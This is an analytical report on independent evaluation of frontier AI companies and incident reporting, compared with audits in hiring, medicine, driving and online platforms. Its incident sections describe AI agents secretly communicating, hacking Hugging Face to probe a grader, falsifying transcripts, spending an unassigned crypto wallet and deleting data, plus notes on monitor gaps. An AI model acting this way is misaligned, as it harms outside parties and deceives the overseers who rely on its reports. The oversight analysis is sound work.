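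The question about internal use will be the hardest to answer, because Apollo has to look for something that may never have happened. OpenAI will show Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. But those systems could miss subversion, so Apollo would also need to search a sample of the work they didn't flag.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI will let METR set its own priorities within that run, which gives METR a better chance of finding problems nobody at the company had thought of. But the result will cover only one run, and OpenAI may train its next model differently.

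OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already spent three weeks testing these systems and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this. The second assessment would give METR a chance to check the patches.

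Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade without doing the task properly. Transluce can read past transcripts and run some tests of its own, so it should find cases that OpenAI's tests missed. The assessment will last six weeks, which is a short time for this work, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller one in early 2027.

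Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems fair, because Goodfire may help make the models safer without telling the public whether OpenAI has fixed their problems.

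OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they should help with dangers that arise before release but will provide little evidence about how often ChatGPT gives the public bad answers.

### The dispute over "employee-level" access

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Critics say the November agreements fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access is very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI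 before any substantive conversation.

Von Arx objects that assessors need such conversations to find their blind spots. A company can hand over everything an assessor asks for and still leave out something important that the assessor did not know existed. An ordinary employee might hear about it at lunch or see colleagues discussing it online.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI says its staff are giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for specific safety claims. Anthropic also limits what assessors may publish. It says some of its information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

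Narrow access can be enough to test a narrow claim. For example, an assessor does not need to read all of a company's messages to test whether a monitor catches known examples of sabotage. But Altman promised a different programme. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they do not meet Altman's commitment.

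Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger as described. But METR did about nine of its eleven weeks of research there before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the study is weak evidence of what that access can produce. Assessors need more than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### Assessors' conflicts of interest

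Assessors who take no fees can still have reasons to please a company. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had an unconflicted colleague review that person's work. The review would catch a biased calculation but might not reveal a question that the assessor chose not to ask. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosure and "cool off" periods.

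*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the problem goes well beyond one job offer. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people who work for them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similarly close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

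METR's finances partly protect it from pressure by AI companies. It accepts access and free use of models from them but no payment for its assessments, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR would lose little money by offending a company, but it could lose the access it needs to do this work. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

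The evidence is mixed on whether this pressure changes what METR publishes. METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning about one risk and drawn attention to how much Anthropic redacted from the research-speed study. But METR also says its relationships with companies influenced what it left out of the Frontier Risk Report. Gyges is therefore right that METR does not have an accountant's independence, though its record does not suggest that it simply says what companies want.

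Goodfire has a different possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm has a financial reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it, although refusing such an offer is some evidence of independence. Studies in other industries have measured how much it matters who pays an auditor, but nobody has done this for embedded AI assessors.

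### Relying on evidence that the public cannot see

METR's conclusion carries less weight the more often METR would reach it by mistake. Suppose a reader initially thinks Anthropic's pace is equally likely to have doubled or to have risen only slightly. Suppose also that METR would report a real doubling 90 per cent of the time. If METR would mistakenly report a doubling 10 per cent of the time when the pace had risen only slightly, its report raises the probability of a doubling from 50 to 90 per cent. At an error rate of 30 per cent, the probability rises only to 75 per cent. Nobody has measured METR's real error rate.

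There are some reasons to trust the conclusion about research speed. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed. It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred, since rapid progress might attract investors but also invite regulation. And because METR could state where redactions mattered, readers know to put less trust in the 80 per cent attributed to AI than in the rise in benchmark scores.

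The public can check part of the conclusion later. If scores keep rising by 29 points a year, they will be about seven points higher after six months than if growth had returned to 15 points a year. Anthropic's released models should eventually show which happened, but not how much of the progress AI caused. Readers will still depend on METR's judgement for that.

A second assessor could help by examining the same unredacted evidence without first seeing METR's conclusion. If the two disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was ambiguous, even if Anthropic kept it secret. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see Transluce's full report, but the committee is a weaker substitute for an outside reader because it belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

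Anthropic could also agree to publish redacted evidence once it would no longer help competitors, perhaps after a year. METR could give its forecasts to a third party before each new model is ready and publish them when the model's scores become public. After several rounds, readers would have a record of how often METR's judgements had been right, including those based on evidence readers had never seen.

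## Incident reports and investigations

An incident, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, proves that a behaviour is possible in circumstances that no assessor designed. A single incident is enough to refute a claim that the behaviour never happens. If investigators can get the records, they may also find out why it happened, which is often more useful for predicting what the next system will do than knowing that it did.

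*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have caused harm. Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly a product:

*reported incidents = amount of use × true rate × share detected × share disclosed*

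Suppose one company's agents did a million tasks in a year and had 100 incidents, while another's did 100,000 tasks and had ten. Both had 10 incidents per 100,000 tasks. If the first company detected and published a fifth of its incidents and the second detected and published 60 per cent, they would report 20 and six. A reader who saw only those counts would think the first company's agents were much worse.

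Published lists of AI incidents leave out those that were never publicly reported. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only incidents with enough detail, so the difference may be mainly because Anthropic described more of its incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entries, such as *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), rely on news articles, so the monitor will miss incidents that no journalist hears about.

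In July 2026, Anthropic published one of the few incident counts that include the total number of cases reviewed. It had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents involving six runs, or about four runs in 100,000. Three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs.

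The right denominator for the incident rate is also unclear. The incidents happened because a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation with no internet access. If only 1,000 of the runs had that connection, the rate among them would be six in 1,000, about 140 times higher than the rate across all runs.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

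In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. The researchers published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation.

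The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including how the agents reasoned, whether the agents worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident. The investigators could read what the agents had written and done, but they could not test whether the model would still misbehave if given an easier task or clearer instructions.

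OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They had worked out the answers but believed a grader would read their records and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this grader. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

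The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among the few exceptions, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown how much they influenced one another.

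At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records METR found were small trials, and the reasoning behind them was about fooling the grader rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler falsification that it had missed, which is a serious problem for any investigation that depends on transcripts.

### What the investigators could not settle

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives stronger evidence about the cause. Before the incident, none of the company's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that a model had solved.

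OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes this came from training agents to work in teams. The explanation is plausible, but a rise during training does not show which part of the training caused it. To find out, someone would have to train a similar model without training it for teamwork and compare the two.

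The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. An assessor would most need answers to these four omitted questions to predict the next incident.

The evidence also changed a lot between visits. On the first two, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

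OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. The investigators repeated the check and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. They discovered only on this third visit that agents had falsified some of the records, so a report based on the first two visits would have missed it.

The investigators could not read all of this material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another developer could have rechecked a sample.

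METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Selection and delay in OpenAI's published cases

Outsiders revealed another incident before OpenAI did. In early September, a group of researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German coding wiki since mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". But anyone estimating how often such incidents happen needs to know about similar ones, because a second incident is evidence that the first was not isolated.

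Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' activity extended beyond the wiki and was more widespread than people had believed. For example, a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times.

On September 16, OpenAI published six more cases and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six cases came from the training and evaluation of unreleased models (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). They therefore provide little evidence about how often ChatGPT behaves unsafely in public use.

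By October 16, OpenAI's list had grown to 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent some of the money.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When outsiders learned OpenAI was involved |
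|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages and the Hugging Face breach | From May 12 | Some signs in late May; security alert on July 19 | July 21 |
| Edits to the German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before the public learned | Early September |
| Payment from the cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | October |
| False reports by an AI grader | October 6 | By October 16 | By October 16 |

The concentration of cases in May and June could mean that the agents behaved worst then. It could also mean that OpenAI searched those months most carefully after the Hugging Face breach, or that it has not yet found the later cases.

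Delays in finding incidents can make a constant problem seem to be disappearing. Suppose ten incidents happen every month. The company has found three of them by the end of the same month, six by the end of the next and nine by the end of the month after that. At the end of September, its list will contain nine incidents from July, six from August and three from September.

Delay also harms the people affected. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but for about three months the government had no reason to check. After that long, an organisation may no longer have the logs it needs to investigate.

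These delays weaken one reason METR gave for reassurance in its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, which was that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without a major incident are good evidence against harms that users notice at once, such as deleted files, but much weaker evidence against misconduct that a company finds only by searching old logs.

### Anthropic's incidents and the planned review

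On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a second incident involving Anthropic's models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. In the cases Anthropic found in July, Claude's instructions had described a simulation, so it might have treated its targets as imaginary. That explanation is less convincing here because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

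Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. These are Anthropic's own conclusions, and it planned an independent review by METR.

The terms Anthropic announced for an investigation of its July cases are broader than those for the Hugging Face investigation. They give METR eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. They also allow employees to share confidential information with METR. With this access, METR could examine whether the incidents belonged to a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. METR's front page listed no report on the Anthropic incidents on December 5, 2026, so the outcome is still unknown.

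### Reporting duties and their gaps

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines these narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation and triggered no mandatory report. A definition that excludes evaluations will miss many warning signs, because companies often test new models with some safeguards switched off.

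The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The wiki incident does not clearly fit any of these categories.

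The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident. A company that discovers a June breach in September can therefore report it three months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The rule also gives companies a reason not to search hard for incidents. And it may be hard to tell when a large company became aware of something. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July security response did not know how significant this was.

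*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain information and give it to investigators on request. A legal duty to do this would help most with incidents that take months to discover. Public authorities may also be able to compel a company to produce evidence that METR could only ask for. According to The Next Web, 15 states demanded that evidence of the Hugging Face breach be kept, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating.

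### Whether investigations improve forecasts

At least one forecast was right about the kind of problem that would occur. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol had predicted that it would take actions such as deleting data without permission more often than the previous model. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes later reports from several developers that the model had deleted their data without permission. These reports cannot confirm the predicted increase because they do not give a rate for either model.

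METR's Frontier Risk Report had also warned that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The July incident came close to this, since the agents had permission to run but not to communicate or attack anyone. Even so, one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. A general warning can lead a company to improve its monitoring, but the company may still not know where to look.

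OpenAI's first attempt at a fix shows why it helps to understand the cause of an incident. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI's security team closed one route they had used and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased their messages. By July 8, the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. They still had the same impossible tasks and the same tendency to look for a way around them. An assessor testing a fix like this should check both that the old route is closed and whether agents still look for another.

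A test may also have too few agents to show rare behaviour. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent's request for help started the main exchange of messages. If one agent in 10,000 would start such an exchange, a test with 100 agents has only about a 1 per cent chance of producing one, although hundreds of agents might join once it began.

OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all training and evaluation activity for misbehaviour. It found the October 6 incident within ten days, which is encouraging, but its list could not yet include any October incident that takes three months to find.

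According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. For the log to support forecasts, companies would also need to record how many runs of each kind took place, how many a monitor checked, when each incident happened, and when it was discovered. Assessors could then compare incident rates before and after a fix.

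A common record could also help estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. Suppose a company's monitors find 20 incidents, the owners of affected websites find ten, and four appear on both lists. The company found 40 per cent of the owners' incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. The real number would probably be higher, because both groups are more likely to find the most conspicuous incidents.

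## Results of recurring independent review in hiring, medicine, transport and online platforms

Outsiders have reviewed narrower automated systems for longer than they have reviewed AI companies. The law requires some of these reviews every year. Others began when researchers checked a widely used product on their own initiative.

### New York City's annual hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers employers who use software to score or screen applicants for jobs and promotions. Each year, these employers must hire an independent auditor and post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell applicants that they use the software.

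The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, does not require employers to address a disparity they find.

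A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were obeying it. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, and in all they obtained audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

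The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use identical software, but only one might need an audit because it gave the software's score more weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law or had nothing to audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nobody can calculate what share of employers comply without knowing how many use tools that the law covers.

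Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the few audits that employers posted were below 0.8, but employers choose what to post. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Their reluctance makes financial sense, because Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, and a bad audit could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

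### What the posted audits could show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This may be compatible with only nine of 386 ratios (2.3 per cent) being below 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 30 ratios and each had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, there would be about an even chance that at least one was.

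Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and assesses another 40 people whose sex nobody recorded. The true ratio would be 0.64 if all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, and about 1.2 if they were all women whom it advanced.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the most extreme case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 per cent. A reported ratio of 0.9 may therefore be weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8, though neither figure estimates how many tools discriminate.

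Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In some cases, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Employers can also post an audit based on pooled data from many companies, which may include little or nothing from their own hiring.

The yearly audits were hard to use to tell whether tools were becoming fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old one could compare them. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, and few gave enough detail about the tool to show whether it had changed. If a ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.85, the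 tool might have become fairer, different people might have applied, or the auditor might have chosen different data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) traces many of these difficulties to the rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### One vendor's records, job by job

A much better dataset came from pymetrics, a vendor that let researchers see its records and could not edit or block their research. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by pymetrics, whose software then recommended some of them to the employer.

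The software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similar overall results and found no cause for concern. But American guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6 per cent of those they could test had an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a difference too large to attribute to chance.

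Pooling data across jobs can hide disparities that cancel out. If a tool advances 30 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white applicants for one job, and the reverse for another job with the same number of applicants from each group, both groups have a pooled rate of 40 per cent. A New York auditor who pools data this way could therefore report a good ratio for a tool that disadvantages Black applicants for some jobs.

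The positions with these disparities received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. This is partly because a disparity is easier to confirm in a job with many applicants, but it also means that counting positions understates how many people the problem affects.

Checks during development had not prevented these disparities. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid such disparities. Records of real applicants showed the results across the company's models after release, but about 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race.

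### How well the city checked compliance

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

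This is a rare case in which two reviewers judged the same material. If all 17 were real violations, the department had caught at most about 6 per cent of them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had posted an audit, so even a perfect review of them could not have found an employer that had posted nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

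*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. The department promised to track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the 17 potential problems. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although its methods would probably have missed such evidence. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

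According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Stronger enforcement could increase the number of audits, but an employer could still satisfy the law with an audit that used pooled data and produced a poor result.

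### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Medical algorithms are easier to check because hospitals record what happens to patients whether or not an algorithm predicted it. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals adopted the first version although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed it.

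*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

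At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning can change how many alerts staff receive, but moving the threshold cannot change the AUC.

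The result also depends on when researchers stop counting a patient's scores. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A warning that comes after the doctor has acted can be accurate but too late to be useful. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found an AUC of 0.62 when they counted every score from before a patient met the definition of sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after staff had begun to suspect sepsis.

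Other hospitals got different results. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside estimates of the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic's own figures fall at the top of this range, so they could have been correct for the hospitals and methods the company used, but it would be a mistake to expect the same accuracy elsewhere.

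Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version gave each patient measurement the same weight at every hospital, whereas the second learns from each hospital's own records. Independent criticism of the first version came before this change, but the timing alone does not prove that the criticism caused it.

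The second version performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But accuracy still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms, as is common when a condition is rare. The study recommends that every hospital check the model on its own patients, which is more important because the model is trained separately at each hospital.

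American rules do not generally require hospitals or manufacturers to arrange such regular independent checks. Final FDA guidance from December 2024 describes how a manufacturer can get planned updates to an AI device approved in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect drift. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but this is a poor way to find a sepsis model that misses cases, because staff will naturally blame the infection when a patient deteriorates without an alert.

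### Crash reports and miles driven

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), America's road-safety regulator, began requiring companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver assistance. Its first figures, which covered about ten months, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which Tesla accounted for 273.

NHTSA warned readers not to compare companies by these crash counts. Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most competitors, and its cars automatically sent it crash data, so it learned of crashes that other carmakers might have missed. The figures also did not include the miles driven with driver assistance on.

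Waymo publishes the miles its driverless cars travel, so incident rates can be calculated. Insurance claims provide a further check because people outside the company file them. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted claims for which Waymo was liable over 25.3 million miles. They found nine for property damage, compared with about 78 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and two for injury, compared with about 26. Although Waymo employees took part in the study, they would have had difficulty hiding many claims from an insurer.

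Claims are common enough to show a clear difference after 25 million miles. Deaths are not, as the calculations for driverless cars showed.

A company can also leave something out of a mandatory report. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California's vehicle regulator said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and within weeks of the crash it suspended the driverless permits it had granted Cruise. The omission was hard to sustain because two regulators were involved and there was a video recording. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

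Even accurate crash statistics can miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its school buses, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped buses 19 times. Because the district kept recording, it could show that at least five of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. That December, Waymo issued a recall to correct the software fault, which its low injury rate had not revealed.

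The reporting rules also changed in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driverless-car crashes that caused only property damage under a $1,000 threshold. Simple counts from before and after that date are therefore not comparable, but an analyst can still compare rates by excluding these minor crashes from the earlier period.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditors examine whether the company meets its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks its service creates, dealing with complaints and keeping a public archive of advertisements. They give an opinion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The platforms published their first reports in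 late 2024.

These audits, like those Illinois will require, mainly provide evidence about compliance. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a process for removing illegal posts without measuring how many such posts its users see. The act requires measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" but sets few numerical standards for judging them. Two auditors might therefore disagree about the same complaints system, one accepting it because the company had a written procedure and the other rejecting it because most users waited a month for an answer.

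The annual reports cannot show how often auditors would disagree about the same facts, because a platform normally hires one audit firm at a time. When two platforms receive different opinions, the difference may come from the platforms or from their auditors. In New York, people learned how far two reviewers could differ only because the Comptroller repeated the city's work.

The European Commission also conducts its own investigations. In December 2025, in its first decision of this kind, it fined the social network X €120 million over misleading blue check marks, a faulty archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. The Commission therefore did not need an audit to begin, though audits could still help it decide where to look.

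The platforms choose and pay their auditors. The act bars fees that depend on the result and limits what other work an auditor can do for the platform. These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still have reason to be lenient to win the next contract, a concern that Brundage and colleagues raise.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to commission a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

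Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which stayed under the old rules. In the other group, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate technical team remeasured emissions at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the team's.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Honest mistakes should have gone in both directions instead of clustering just below the limit.

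Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement. The worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear a penalty once the regulator received accurate reports, made the largest cuts.

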